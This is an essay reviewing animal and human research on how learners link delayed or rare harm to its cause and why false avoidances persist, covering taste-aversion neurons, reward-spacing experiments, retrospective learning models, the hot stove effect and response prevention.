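Chemical signals can outlast a drink. *Long-term sugar consumption alters extracellular dopamine and acetylcholine levels* studied rats, and looked at the nucleus accumbens rather than the amygdala. When the rats first drank sugar, acetylcholine rose and stayed up for 30 minutes, then returned to normal within an hour. A second drink caused no such rise. Rats can learn taste aversions over delays much longer than an hour, so if the amygdala works in a similar way, the acetylcholine must cause changes that outlast the rise.

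Acetylcholine does more than signal that something is bad. *Scopolamine infusion in the basolateral amygdala after saccharin intake* reports that rats came to avoid harmless saccharin after researchers blocked acetylcholine receptors in a neighbouring part of the amygdala. Acetylcholine there may help an animal learn that a taste is safe.

### Why a trace and recall can both be true

A library can find a book without anyone having held it open since the last reader left, as long as the catalogue records where it is. In the same way, neurons can stop firing but stay chemically marked. The illness signal then reaches many neurons, and the marked ones respond most. The curry-and-toast formula can describe this if the size of the starting tag replaces prior suspicion:

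response to illness ∝ strength of illness signal × starting tag × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose a new flavour leaves a tag of strength 10 and a familiar one a tag of strength 1, and both halve every hour. If illness comes 30 minutes after both drinks, the tags have fallen to about 7.1 and 0.7. The new flavour's neurons then respond to the illness ten times as strongly as the familiar flavour's, even though neither group has fired since the drink.

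Such a tag is an eligibility trace, since an eligibility trace doesn't require neurons to keep firing. The recordings therefore rule out continuous activity as the trace, but they don't rule out the contiguity view. They do make a version of that view based on time alone less plausible, because novelty seems to affect the tag's initial strength. Zimmerman told The Transmitter that the suspicion of food is an "evolutionarily hard-wired prior". The mouse experiments can't show that this suspicion is inherited, but the results from day-old rat pups suggest that at least the link between taste and illness is.

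This kind of recall doesn't require the mouse to remember the meal the way a person remembers dinner, and it involves no reasoning about causes. A person who knows that chemotherapy caused the nausea could still have flavour neurons that respond to the illness signal, which may be why the knowledge doesn't prevent the aversion.

### Separate cells for the drink and the illness

If drinking leaves a tag, interfering with the brain only during the drink should prevent an aversion, even if the illness that follows is normal. Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues (2025) found that it did in *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, a study of how animals know when to stop eating.

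The researchers first recorded from individual CGRP neurons in hungry mice that drank a liquid food and then got lithium. The drink activated 23 per cent of the neurons within seconds, and the lithium activated 43 per cent, much more slowly. Only 4 per cent responded to both. The result was similar when a mould toxin made the mice ill instead. The neurons had looked like one illness group but were mostly two groups that act at different stages.

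Jarvie and colleagues then used light to silence CGRP neurons while mice drank sucralose, a sweetener they had not tasted before. They turned the light off before injecting lithium, so the neurons could respond to the illness as usual. After two rounds, these mice had not developed the aversion that control mice had. The silencing did not change how much the mice drank the first time or how much they liked sweet drinks, so it seems to have prevented them from learning the aversion rather than from tasting the sucralose.

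This is the best evidence so far that later learning depends on something that happens during the drink. Zimmerman and colleagues had attempted a similar test by activating the lateral septum, a region that responds to familiar flavours, while mice drank a new one. The mice learned less, and the later illness activated their amygdala less. But the drug they used, given 45 minutes before the session, may still have been working when the illness came, whereas light can be switched off when the drink ends.

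Jarvie and colleagues suggest that the drinking neurons may tag amygdala neurons for later reactivation, though they have not tested this. The drinking neurons appear to register that the animal is swallowing something. They responded to sugar, fat, salt water and sweetener, and to liquids the mice had drunk many times, but hardly ever when a mouse licked an empty spout. If they do tag amygdala neurons, something else must signal which flavour it was and whether it was new.

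The discovery also makes one of Zimmerman's results harder to interpret. Destroying all the CGRP neurons before the experiment would have removed both the drinking neurons and the illness neurons. The flavour neurons may have failed to reactivate because the illness signal was weak, because the drink never tagged them, or both.

### When there is more than one suspect

Each mouse that Zimmerman and colleagues recorded during an illness had tasted only one new flavour that day, with water as the alternative, whereas most meals contain several flavours. Their results therefore show that the brain can link illness to a flavour after a delay, but hardly test how it selects among several possible flavours. They call it an open question how well the illness signal can pick out one recent new flavour from others.

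Suppose a mouse drinks a new grape drink, then a new cherry drink two hours later, and falls ill half an hour after that. If each tag's strength halves every hour, the grape tag has fallen to 18 per cent of its starting strength and the cherry tag to 71 per cent. Under the tag formula, the cherry should therefore get four times as much blame as the grape. But if the tags are independent, the grape should get as much blame as it would have if the mouse had never drunk the cherry.

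In Revusky's experiment and in those of Kwok and Boakes, rats that had a second drink before the illness formed a weaker aversion to the first. The two flavours must therefore compete at some stage, and recordings from a mouse given two new flavours before an illness could help to show at what stage. If only the neurons for one flavour fired during the illness, the brain would already have selected that flavour by then. If the neurons for both fired strongly, the competition would have to come later, as the memory forms.

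Whether an animal can change its mind about which food made it ill depends partly on when its brain links food to illness. Kwok and Boakes's rats did not become warier of the sugar after they learned that the sour drink was harmless. Reactivation could explain this. If illness strengthens aversion only to the flavours whose neurons it reactivates, and the sugar lost out to the sour drink at that point, the rats stored no link between sugar and illness that later evidence could revive. A learner that inferred causes would keep the evidence about both drinks and then suspect the sugar more. No one has yet recorded these neurons while an animal gets evidence that the food it blamed is harmless.

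### Choosing a shock that comes late

It isn't clear how far this applies beyond food. *Mouse brains hint at why it's so hard to forget food poisoning*, in Science News, quotes the neuroscientist Richard Palmiter, one of Fleming's co-authors, as saying that mice don't learn if even a minute passes between pressing a lever and getting a treat. CGRP neurons respond to many kinds of danger, and some researchers regard them as a general alarm. If the alarm is much the same for food and for other threats, the unusual part of taste learning is probably the tag that the flavour leaves.

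Researchers have mostly studied delayed shock by switching off brain regions and watching what animals choose. In *Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex and Basolateral Amygdala Regulate Sensitivity to Delayed Punishment*, Liley, Gabriel and Simon (2022) used the choice described earlier, between one safe pellet and three pellets followed by a shock up to 16 seconds later. Before some sessions, they injected drugs that temporarily silenced one of two regions. The lateral orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, helps animals weigh the outcomes of a choice. The basolateral amygdala, next to the central amygdala, helps them learn which things are good or bad.

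Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex made rats more cautious when the shock was delayed by 16 seconds, reducing their choices of the three pellets by about 37 percentage points. It caused no significant change at delays of eight seconds or less. Liley and colleagues then trained other rats with the delays in reverse order, from longest to shortest. Silencing again reduced choices of the three pellets at the 16-second delay, by about 26 points, but the overall analysis of that version found no significant effect.

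Liley and colleagues argue that this counts against one explanation of why rats accept late shocks, that they do not see them coming. The orbitofrontal cortex helps animals anticipate outcomes, so silencing it should have made such rats even less aware of the shock and more willing to risk it. Instead, they became less willing, and Liley and colleagues conclude that the region normally helps rats to discount a late shock. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the region having the same role in this task as in others. With the region silenced, the rats also chose the three pellets less often, by 22 percentage points, when there was no shock. That drop was not statistically significant, but with only 12 rats in the study, silencing may still have made the larger reward less attractive.

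The evidence on the basolateral amygdala is weaker. In sessions where the delays grew longer, silencing it reduced choices of the three pellets by about 24 points when the shock was delayed 16 seconds, but also by 19 points when there was no shock. Both conditions came at the end of the session, when rats were skipping more trials. Silencing had no effect when the delays ran in the reverse order, so the time in the session may have mattered more than the delay.

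Neither result shows how a rat works out that a lever caused a late shock. The rats had already trained for weeks, and each time the delay changed, they had to try both levers before they could choose freely. The drugs also acted during the choice, the wait and the shock. To find out whether a lever press leaves a tag in the brain, as a flavour does, researchers would need to silence a brain region only during the press or only during the wait, in rats that had not yet learned what the lever did.

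## Whether rare punishment teaches less or more per event

A learner that is seldom punished has less to go on overall, but how much it learns from each punishment that does come is a separate matter, on which models of learning disagree. In most of them, learning proceeds one experience, or trial, at a time:

new prediction = old prediction + α × (outcome − old prediction)

Here α is the learning rate, usually a fixed number. Under this rule, 50 shocks in an hour teach far more than six. In retrospective models, the learner learns when the outcome arrives, by looking back at what came before it. In one such model, the learner learns more from an outcome the longer it has been since the last one, so six shocks in an hour could teach as much as 50.

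In the earlier example, one act is harmless and the other brings punishment one time in a hundred. An ideal learner can identify the harmful act from a single punishment, just as it could if punishment were certain. But it learns less from each unpunished trial, which is now only weak evidence that an act is harmless. Recent experiments on mice suggest that real animals learn differently.

### Ten times the wait, a tenth of the pairings

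In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and got a drop of sugar water one second after it ended. One group of 19 mice waited about 60 seconds between trials, and another 19 waited about 600. Both groups trained for roughly an hour a day, so the first got 50 pairings of tone and sugar a day and the second got six. Mice that had learned the connection licked the spout before the sugar came.

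The mice with the short wait took an average of 94 pairings to start doing this, not counting two that never learned, while the mice with the long wait took 8.8. Both groups needed about the same total training time, so removing nine out of ten pairings did not slow their learning.

Two more groups, with waits of 30 and 300 seconds, took 176 and 17 pairings. Over this range, the number of pairings needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the time between rewards, so every group needed roughly an hour and a half of training. The rule did not hold when Burke and colleagues made mice wait an hour. Those mice should have learned after 1.3 pairings but took 3.6, which is still very few.

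The team also recorded dopamine, a brain chemical that most researchers think signals how far a reward differs from what the animal expected. As mice learn, the tone itself starts to trigger dopamine. This took 36 pairings with the short wait and 3.6 with the long one, and happened in both groups well before the mice began to lick.

In a smaller experiment with shocks, fifteen mice heard a 15-second tone and got a one-second foot shock two seconds after it ended. The shocks came about 45 seconds apart for eight mice and about 135 seconds apart for the other seven. The mice with the longer spacing learned to freeze at the tone in about a third as many pairings, again in about the same total time. Two spacings can't establish a precise law, but the result is in the same direction as the results with sugar.

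Longer waits change other things besides the time between rewards, and Burke and colleagues tested several of them:

- **Fewer rewards a day.** Mice with six rewards a day might be thirstier, or find the sugar more of a novelty. But mice that got only six a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per pairing as those that got 50.
- **More time in the chamber without sugar.** Keeping the mice there for another 55 minutes after their six closely spaced trials made no significant difference.
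- **Fewer sounds.** Mice with the long wait still learned in about nine pairings when they heard a different, meaningless tone every minute or so.
- **Fewer treats of any kind.** Free chocolate milk between the sugar trials slowed learning only slightly, to 12 pairings. If every treat had counted equally, the mice should have needed about 27.

The last result suggests that the wait that matters is mostly the wait since the previous outcome of the same kind. If harm works the same way, an animal that often gets mild shocks could still learn quickly from its first illness in months.

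### Looking back from the outcome

Burke's laboratory had earlier proposed a retrospective model called ANCCR, short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. In this model, each reward or shock updates an estimate of how often the cue comes before it. The model compares that with how often the cue occurs anyway, since a tone that sounds all day will precede every shock by chance. It then turns the backward estimate into a forward prediction with Bayes' rule:

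p(outcome | cue) = p(cue | outcome) × p(outcome) / p(cue)

Suppose a mouse hears 50 tones in a day and gets sugar after five of them. A tone came before every reward, so the first term, the probability that a tone preceded a given reward, is 1. Rewards were a tenth as common as tones, so the forward prediction is 1 × 5/50, or 0.1.

This calculation works only if all its parts cover the same stretch of the past. The model revises the overall rates of cues and outcomes continuously, but it revises the backward estimate only when an outcome comes. If outcomes become ten times rarer, each one has to change the estimate about ten times as much, or the estimate will rest on much older experience than the rates do. The learning rate therefore depends on the time between outcomes, T:

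α = 1 − (1 − α₀)^(T/dt)

Here dt is the length of one time step and α₀ is the small, fixed rate at which the model revises the overall rates. The values that best fit the mouse data are a dt of 0.2 seconds and an α₀ of 0.00004. With these values, a reward moves the estimate about 1.3 per cent of the way towards the new evidence if rewards come every minute, 11 per cent if they come every ten minutes and 51 per cent if they come every hour.

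The proportional rule has to fail eventually, because no single event can move an estimate more than 100 per cent of the way. In these figures, increasing the wait sixfold, from ten minutes to an hour, raises the learning rate only 4.5 times. The mice gained even less from the longer wait, which cut the number of pairings they needed by a factor of about 2.4.

ANCCR fitted the data better than two established models, both of which wrongly predicted that longer waits would lengthen the total training time. But when the researchers added the new learning rate to one of the established models, it came fairly close to ANCCR's fit. They call this fix ad hoc because nothing in that model explains why the rate should depend on the wait. That criticism is fair, but it also means the spacing result is much better established than its explanation.

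A different measurement also favours the retrospective model. In mice that got sugar after only half the tones, the tone began to trigger dopamine after about 25 unrewarded tones, but dopamine began to dip when the sugar failed to come only after about 107 unrewarded tones. If dopamine simply reflected the gap between expectation and result, both changes should have appeared at about the same time, once the mouse had come to expect sugar.

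The model can also account for something like learned safety. An animal that has met a cue many times without consequence has learned that the cue is common, so it needs more pairings before it treats the cue as a sign of anything.

### Punishing every act or only some

In Burke's experiments, the outcome did not depend on what the mice did. Research on punishing only some acts seems to support the opposite conclusion, that rare punishment is weak.

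Azrin, Holz and Hake (1963), in *Fixed-Ratio Punishment*, let pigeons earn food at irregular intervals by pecking a key, and shocked them after every *n*th peck. How much the birds pecked overall depended on *n*, the strength of the shock and how hungry they were. Church concludes from this work that animals respond less when a larger share of their responses is punished, and that a shock strong enough to suppress a response it usually follows may have no effect when it follows only occasionally.

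Milder punishments show the same pattern. *Variable-Interval and Variable-Ratio Schedules of Punishment by Timeout from Positive Reinforcement* (Hall, 2015) reviews experiments with timeouts, short periods when no reward is available. In 1968 Thomas gave pigeons two keys that both earned food, and made every 50th, 25th, 10th or 2nd peck on one of them start a timeout. The more often timeouts came, the less the birds pecked that key and the more they pecked the other.

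Clark and colleagues (1973) gave a disruptive eight-year-old girl timeouts of at least three minutes. A timeout for every disruptive act nearly stopped the behaviour, and so did a timeout for every third act on average. One for every fourth act worked slightly less well, and one for every eighth left her about as disruptive as with no punishment. The sharp drop in effect between one in four and one in eight was seen in only one child, who had already been through the stricter regime.

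Learners may also work out when a rare punishment is due and when it is not. Azrin (1956) shocked pigeons for their first peck after a fixed time. The pigeons almost stopped pecking as that time approached, so they received few shocks. Lerman and colleagues (1997) made punishment less frequent for people with profound intellectual disabilities who injured themselves, and for two of them self-injury returned to its original level. The researchers suggested that each punishment had come to signal a period without further punishment.

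None of this shows that each punishment teaches less when punishment is rare. After 1,000 pecks, a pigeon shocked on every 50th peck has had 20 shocks, while a pigeon shocked on every peck has had 1,000, so a fair test has to take the number of shocks into account.

Beecroft, Kruger and Fisher, in *Reward-punishment relationships*, varied how often rats were shocked for pressing a bar for food. The rats earned a pellet for every press, every second press or every fourth press, and got a one-second shock for every press, every fourth or every sixteenth. Each rat continued until it had gone 1,000 seconds without pressing. Rats shocked for every press or every fourth press typically quit after three shocks, and none took more than seven. Of the 12 rats shocked for every sixteenth press, six took more than seven. The rarest shocks therefore suppressed pressing less per shock, as well as less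 per press.

The result changed when the researchers stopped the food. Rats then quit after a few shocks, even when only every sixteenth press brought one. Rats that got neither food nor shocks pressed 234 times on average before quitting, so the rare shocks did make rats quit sooner. Beecroft and colleagues concluded that occasional punishment may be weaker than regular punishment only while the act is still rewarded.

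A rat that gets a pellet for every press and a shock for every sixteenth gets 16 pellets per shock, while a rat shocked on every press gets only one. The first rat has a much better reason to keep pressing, however well it has learned what the bar does. When pressing earns no food, even a small chance of a shock is reason enough to stop. The groups had only four rats each, but the comparison suggests that rare punishment is weak more because of what the rats stood to gain than because of what they had failed to learn.

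### Rare losses in repeated choices

People also tend to put up with rare punishment, even when their losses outweigh their gains. In experiments by the psychologist Ido Erev and his colleagues, people who learn the odds only by making repeated choices tend to choose as if rare losses were rarer than they are. People who instead read a description of the odds tend to give rare losses too much weight.

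One explanation is that people making repeated choices rely on a few past outcomes, which usually don't include rare ones. Suppose a worker gains one point each time they take a shortcut, and an inspector fines them either 30 points one time in 20 or three points half the time. The average fine is 1.5 points either way, so the shortcut loses half a point on average and the worker should avoid it.

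Suppose the worker recalls five past shortcuts at random and takes the shortcut if they add up to a gain. With the rare fine, there is a 77 per cent chance (0.95^5) that none of the five brought a fine, in which case the worker takes the shortcut. With the frequent fine, the five add up to a gain only if at most one of them brought a fine, which has a 19 per cent chance. The worker therefore takes the shortcut about four times as often with the rare fine as with the frequent one. Erev and colleagues have argued on similar grounds that frequent, gentle enforcement can work better than rare, harsh enforcement.

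This fits the planets-and-pirates game, in which players were more likely to continue after the message if attacks had been rare.

Rare events can still teach a lot. If one of the five outcomes the worker recalls is the 30-point fine, it outweighs all the gains and decides the choice. A learner can react strongly to each rare loss and still ignore the risk most of the time, because it usually recalls no recent loss.

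### Two ways for harm to be rare

Harm can be rare because its cause is rare or because the cause usually does no harm. Burke's mice heard the tone less often when the waits were longer, but sugar still followed it every time. When an experimenter shocks a rat for one press in 16, the other 15 presses are safe, which lowers the contingency (how much the act changes the chance of harm). A learner that understood both situations perfectly should respond strongly to a rare cause that always has its effect, and less strongly to a cause that usually has none.

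Burke and colleagues separated these two kinds of rarity by playing the tone every minute but giving sugar after only half the tones in one group and one in ten in another. The table shows medians for the one-in-ten group and averages for all other groups.

| How often the tone came | Tones followed by sugar | Time between rewards | Rewards before the tone triggered dopamine | Rewards before the mice licked at the tone |
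|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute | All | 1 minute | 36 | 94 |
| Every minute | Half | 2 minutes | 22 | 45 |
| Every minute | One in ten | 10 minutes | 5 | 16 |
| Every ten minutes | All | 10 minutes | 3.6 | 8.8 |

Mice learned more from each reward when fewer tones were followed by one. When half as many tones were rewarded, the mice needed half as many rewards to learn. In mice rewarded after one tone in ten, dopamine responded to the tone almost as soon as it did in mice whose rewards were equally far apart but followed every tone. These results also count against an older rule that the speed of learning depends on how the wait between trials compares with the delay from cue to reward. That rule predicts that mice need the same number of rewards whether sugar follows every tone or half of them.

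But the mice's behavioral response was weaker. Two of the ten mice in the half-rewarded group never began to lick reliably at the tone, although their dopamine did respond to it. The eight that learned showed less than half as much extra licking as mice that always got sugar. The one-in-ten group also licked less. In the example with Bayes' rule, the backward estimate is 1 but the forward prediction is only 0.1. A mouse could likewise learn quickly that sugar comes after the tone, and also learn that sugar seldom follows the tone.

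That reconciles most of the evidence. Experiments on occasional punishment measure how much an animal cuts back, which depends on both the forward prediction and the reward for the act, so the measured effect can be weak even if each punishment taught the animal a great deal. People can also know about a rare punishment and carry on, as some did in the study of 195 people described earlier.

Burke and colleagues varied the chance of sugar but not the chance of shock, and their mice could not cause or prevent either. These results alone don't show whether a rat learns more from each shock when only one press in 16 brings one. Beecroft's unfed rats needed only a few shocks on any schedule, so a difference between schedules would be hard to detect.

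### Blame for an accidental companion

If one rare event teaches a great deal, it may also teach the wrong thing. This is an inference from the retrospective model. Suppose a light happens to come on just before one shock and never again. If shocks come every minute, this coincidence raises the model's backward estimate for the light from zero to about 0.013, which is negligible. If they come every hour, it raises the estimate to about 0.51, as if the light came before half of all shocks.

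Later shocks would correct the mistake, because each shock without the light shrinks the estimate. At one shock an hour, the estimate drops to 0.25 after the first shock without the light, 0.12 after the second, and below 0.013 after the sixth. The learner would spend about six hours with a mistake that hardly arises when shocks are frequent. If the next harm is months away, the mistake would go uncorrected until then.

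The risk should be greatest for accompanying cues that are unusual. The model discounts a light that is on most of the day, because it will precede most shocks by chance, but does not discount a light that has never come on before. The learner would therefore tend to blame the same cues that prior expectation favours, such as the one new dish at dinner, but because of how often it has met them rather than because of an inherited bias.

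Subjects might also blame the light less because a tone came before every shock in Burke's experiment. A reliable warning could reduce how much they blame an accidental one, much as a sour drink reduced how much rats blamed sugar water.

Burke and colleagues did not test any of this. Their mice licked a little at the meaningless tones, but the researchers put this down to the tones' resemblance to the one that brought sugar. Bernstein's ice cream experiment comes closer to a test, since the children turned against a flavour that had merely accompanied their treatment. It shows that people can learn to avoid something that happened to accompany a rare illness, but not that they would have learned less if the illness had been common.

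A direct test would need only a small change to the shock experiment. Both groups would get the same tone and shock, with 45 seconds between shocks in one group and 135 in the other, and a light would come on before just one of the shocks. The researchers would later show the mice the light alone. If the learning rate is fixed, both groups should freeze about equally. If it grows with the time between shocks, the 135-second group should freeze more.

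## Why a false avoidance persists

A coincidence, an unfamiliar taste or a wrong guess about causes can start a false avoidance, but something else has to keep it going. People soon drop many mistaken beliefs because later events contradict them. But someone who avoids a thing no longer sees what happens when they don't avoid it, so a mistaken belief about it can last.

In 1953 the psychologists Solomon, Kamin and Wynne trained dogs to jump over a barrier when a signal warned of a shock. They then stopped the shocks permanently but kept giving the signal. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) reports that the dogs were still jumping long after the last shock.

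Jumping made sense at first because the signal predicted a shock. Once the shocks stopped, the dogs were avoiding something harmless, like a diner who has given up a harmless sauce. Each jump ended safely, just as it had when the shocks were on, so a dog that always jumped could not learn that they had stopped.

### Avoidance that outlasts fear

Early psychologists treated avoidance as a reflex. In Bekhterev's experiments, a dog flexed its leg at a signal for shock, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a metronome. But salivating did not affect whether the food came, whereas flexing the leg cancelled the shock. The behaviourists of the time rejected the natural-seeming explanation that the dog flexed its leg to prevent the shock, because it makes an event that never happened the cause of the behaviour.

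Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory offered a solution. The animal first comes to fear the signal through classical conditioning. It then learns to do whatever gets it away from the signal, because that reduces its fear. Preventing the shock is only a by-product. Solomon explains that Mowrer applied the same theory to punishment. A rat that gets shocks for pressing a lever comes to fear the sight and feel of the lever, and not pressing it keeps the fear down.

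But then avoidance should weaken over time. Each time a dog jumps and no shock follows, it has met the signal without the shock, which normally reduces fear, a process psychologists call extinction. With less fear, the next jump brings less relief to reward it, so the dogs should have slowed down and stopped. However, jumping alone doesn't show how afraid they still were, and a dog that jumps at once cuts the signal short, which may have given its fear little chance to fade.

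Krypotos and colleagues list other problems for Mowrer's theory. Rats learn to avoid shocks that come at fixed intervals with no signal, although the theory's defenders reply that the passage of time can serve as the signal. In exposure sessions, patients face what they fear, and those who leave while still afraid improve about as much as those who stay until the fear subsides. The theory predicts that leaving early would reward escape and make patients worse.

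People also avoid things that never accompanied harm. Augustson and Dougher taught people to sort eight symbols into two arbitrary groups, then gave them shocks with one symbol from the first group. When other symbols from that group appeared, people pressed the button that prevented shocks, although those symbols had never come with a shock. Harm from one thing can therefore produce several false avoidances.

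Avoidance eventually fades in some animals. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes rodents that at first got shocks they could not avoid. The experimenters then opened an escape route just as they switched off the shocks. Over the next 20 trials the animals escaped more and more quickly, even though the shocks had stopped. They kept escaping for many trials, but after about 270 they stayed put for longer than the shock had once taken to arrive.

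Moutoussis and colleagues explain this with a model that divides a trial into a series of moments, with the shock at the sixth. Repeated shocks make the earlier moments seem bad too. An animal that learns to leave at the first moment hardly ever reaches the later ones, so they still seem bad after the shocks have stopped. The animal corrects this only when it occasionally slips and leaves late. It then finds the second and third moments harmless and is slower to leave the next time. In this model, avoidance greatly slows the correction of a false belief but does not prevent it.

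An animal that rarely fails to avoid a shock should therefore take the longest to stop avoiding. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* describes a strain of rats, WKY, that avoid shocks almost perfectly and keep doing so after the shocks end. But a lack of evidence that the shocks have ended does not fully explain their persistence. Even when these rats were avoiding less by the end of one session, they avoided again on the first trial of the next.

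Ease of learning may matter for a similar reason. Solomon notes that many dogs learned to cross a shuttlebox reliably after 5 to 15 training trials, whereas dogs that had to flex a paw took roughly 200 to 600. The responses that animals learned quickly also took longer to extinguish, possibly because an animal that has mastered a response rarely fails to make it, and so has few chances to discover that it is useless.

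### The hot stove effect

A false avoidance can last without fear. A learner that feels nothing and accurately averages its past outcomes will also end up avoiding good things if it stops trying whatever has gone badly. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself on a hot stove lid and would never sit on a cold one either.

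Suppose an option pays +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. It is worth taking, since it pays 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. A learner tries it repeatedly and leaves for good as soon as its running average falls below zero. If the loss comes on the first try, the average is −5. If it comes on the fifth, after four gains, the average is −0.2. Any loss in the first five tries therefore drives the learner away, and the chance of at least one is

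1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

If the first loss comes on the sixth try, the average is exactly zero and the learner stays, though later losses can still make it leave. When a total can rise by only one point at a time, the chance that it never falls below zero is the average payoff divided by the chance of a gain, which here is 0.4/0.9, or 44 per cent. The other 56 per cent of learners eventually abandon a good option, nearly three-quarters of them within five tries.

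Early good luck misleads a learner for less time than early bad luck does. If the signs are reversed, the option gives −1 nine times in ten and +5 one time in ten, for an average loss of 0.4. A learner that gets +5 on its first try badly overrates the option, but it keeps choosing it, sees the losses, and stops after 15 more tries on average. The learner that underrates a good option never returns to it, because it gets no further evidence about it.

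In this example the option does sometimes cause the loss, and the learner is wrong only about whether the option is worthwhile overall. The arithmetic is the same when the option didn't cause the loss, as when someone wrongly blames a dish for a stomach bug, or an AI agent abandons a sound approach because of an unrelated fault and stops testing it.

Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when learners adapt slowly or imprecisely, or remember less reliably. A diner who has half forgotten the illness may order the sauce again. But such learners also stay longer with options that are actually bad.

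Complete avoidance is not necessary either. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers learners who merely try a disliked option less often. Suppose the option pays zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Each learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two payoffs averaged above zero, but only once more if they did not. The final averages come out at −0.141 instead of zero, and 58.7 per cent of them are negative. The general formula is

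bias = −σ√k(h − l) / [√(2π)(k + l)(k + h)]

where σ is the standard deviation, k the number of first tries, h the number of further tries after a good start and l the number after a bad one. The bias disappears if h and l are equal, and it grows as payoffs become more variable.

A false avoidance persists because learners return less often to an option that starts badly, so later tries correct a bad first impression less than a good one. If an option's true average payoff is 0 and its first two payoffs average +1, ten more tries should bring the overall average down to about 0.17. If the first two average −1, a single further try should bring it up only to about −0.67. With enough further tries the bias would vanish, even for learners who start badly.

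Denrell shows that allowing for having seen only a few cases reduces the problem but does not remove it. When learners update by Bayes' rule, their beliefs are correct on average across the whole group. Yet if payoffs and prior beliefs both follow a normal distribution, and learners try an option more when they think better of it, most of them end up thinking it worse than the average option of its kind. This happens because learners who start with a low opinion collect little evidence and mostly keep that opinion, while those who start with a high opinion collect more evidence and some change their minds. Most learners therefore end up with a low opinion, and a minority with very high opinions balances the average.

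The mathematics is firmer than the evidence about people. Denrell says that experiments support the effect well, and *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) reviews studies in which the effect could explain why people avoid risks and mistrust others. Someone who wrongly distrusts a stranger avoids them, and so doesn't find out that the stranger can be trusted. But Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, report that even the simple version, with one risky option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. Perhaps people forget, or try things again out of curiosity, more than the simple model allows.

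### Attending to the wrong feature

The hot stove effect requires some bad luck, but Rich and Gureckis describe a trap that doesn't. Suppose that olives make the diner ill only when they come from one shop. If the diner notices the olives but not the shop, all olives seem dangerous. The diner stops eating them, and so never tries the harmless ones that would show that avoiding all olives is too broad a rule.

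Rich and Gureckis tested this on 101 people who played beekeepers. The 16 kinds of cartoon bee differed in their legs, body pattern, wings and antennae. Four kinds were dangerous, and they shared a particular combination of two of these features. Harvesting honey from a friendly hive earned two cents, harvesting from a dangerous one cost ten, and skipping a hive earned nothing. One group learned what a hive contained only if they harvested from it, while the other group found out even when they skipped it.

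After 64 hives, both groups took a test without feedback. Players who had learned only from hives they harvested chose correctly 71.5 per cent of the time, against 81.5 per cent for those who had seen the outcome of every hive. The first group tended to follow a rule based on one feature. Afterwards, 22.9 per cent of them named the right two features, compared with 40.4 per cent of the second group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The first group also estimated that 35.8 per cent of hives were dangerous, while the second group estimated 28.2 per cent. The true figure was 25 per cent.

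A simple rule is hard to abandon because it works fairly well. A player who avoids every bee with one of the two dangerous features gets 75 per cent of choices right and earns 16 cents per 16 hives, compared with 24 cents for the correct rule and a loss of 16 cents for harvesting everywhere. The player has seen the stings stop and has no reason to suspect that they are missing a third of the honey.

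Early in the game, players who could learn only by harvesting took more risks than the others, as if they valued the information, so a lack of curiosity doesn't explain the trap. Rich and Gureckis also ran the task on a computer model of how people learn categories. The model fell into the trap when it learned only from its own choices. It escaped when it got the same amount of feedback about hives chosen at random, and largely escaped when the researchers stopped it from shifting its attention between features. The trap therefore depends on which evidence is missing and on narrowing attention to the features that seemed important early on.

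### Relief and safety signals

Avoidance may also be rewarding. When people expect something unpleasant and it doesn't happen, they feel relief, and a cue that accompanies the relief can become attractive. Psychologists call this cue a safety signal. It differs from learned safety, in which the learner finds that the feared thing is harmless, because a safety signal implies that a danger remains.

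Rats press a lever more if a safety signal follows the press. *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans* (Urcelay) reports five experiments that tested for the same effect in people. In the first, 72 participants saw striped patterns, some of which warned of an unpleasant picture. Pressing the space bar at the right time prevented the picture and brought up a coloured square. Participants then saw two new patterns, halfway between the dangerous and the safe ones, and the unpleasant pictures stopped without participants being told. They pressed more during the pattern where pressing brought up the square than during the one where it brought up nothing.

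Later experiments tested whether people prefer a press that does something to one that does nothing. In these experiments, pressing for the second pattern made a different shape appear on the screen. When the new shape differed from the square in both form and colour, people still pressed more for the familiar square. When it was another square in a different colour, they pressed equally for both, perhaps because the two squares looked too similar. The effect appeared in four of the five experiments, including one in which the threat was a loud noise.

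This could help explain why avoidance outlasts fear, but it is unlikely to be the only reason. In earlier studies that Urcelay describes, people reported the most relief early in training, as one would expect if relief depends on how likely the harm seems. People also pressed less often as Urcelay's tests without unpleasant pictures went on, although the decline in the first experiment was not statistically significant. A safety signal may keep an avoidance going for a while after the danger has passed, but these tests were too short to show whether it can do so for years.

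### Blocking the avoidance

If avoidance hides the evidence, preventing the avoidance should reveal that no harm follows. Therapists call this response prevention. A patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder might touch a door handle and then not wash. Moutoussis and colleagues note that this is the first-line treatment for adults with the disorder in England. In their model, it only has to weaken the false belief enough for the patient to stop avoiding, and ordinary experience can then correct what remains of the belief.

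Blocking the avoidance response has had encouraging but mixed results in animals. Solomon, Kamin and Wynne blocked some of their dogs with a glass barrier, but not all of them stopped jumping afterwards. In later work with rats and weaker shocks, blocking the response made avoidance fade faster than leaving the rats free to avoid. The amount of practice also matters. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* compared rats that had spent 8 or 20 days learning to step onto a safe platform when a tone sounded. During four days with the platform blocked and no shocks, the rats with more training remained more afraid, and they kept avoiding afterwards. Practice may matter more than avoidance itself. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* found that rats that had avoided shocks had no more trouble unlearning than partners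 that got the same tones and shocks but could not control them, and in one of its experiments the rats had only two days of avoidance training.

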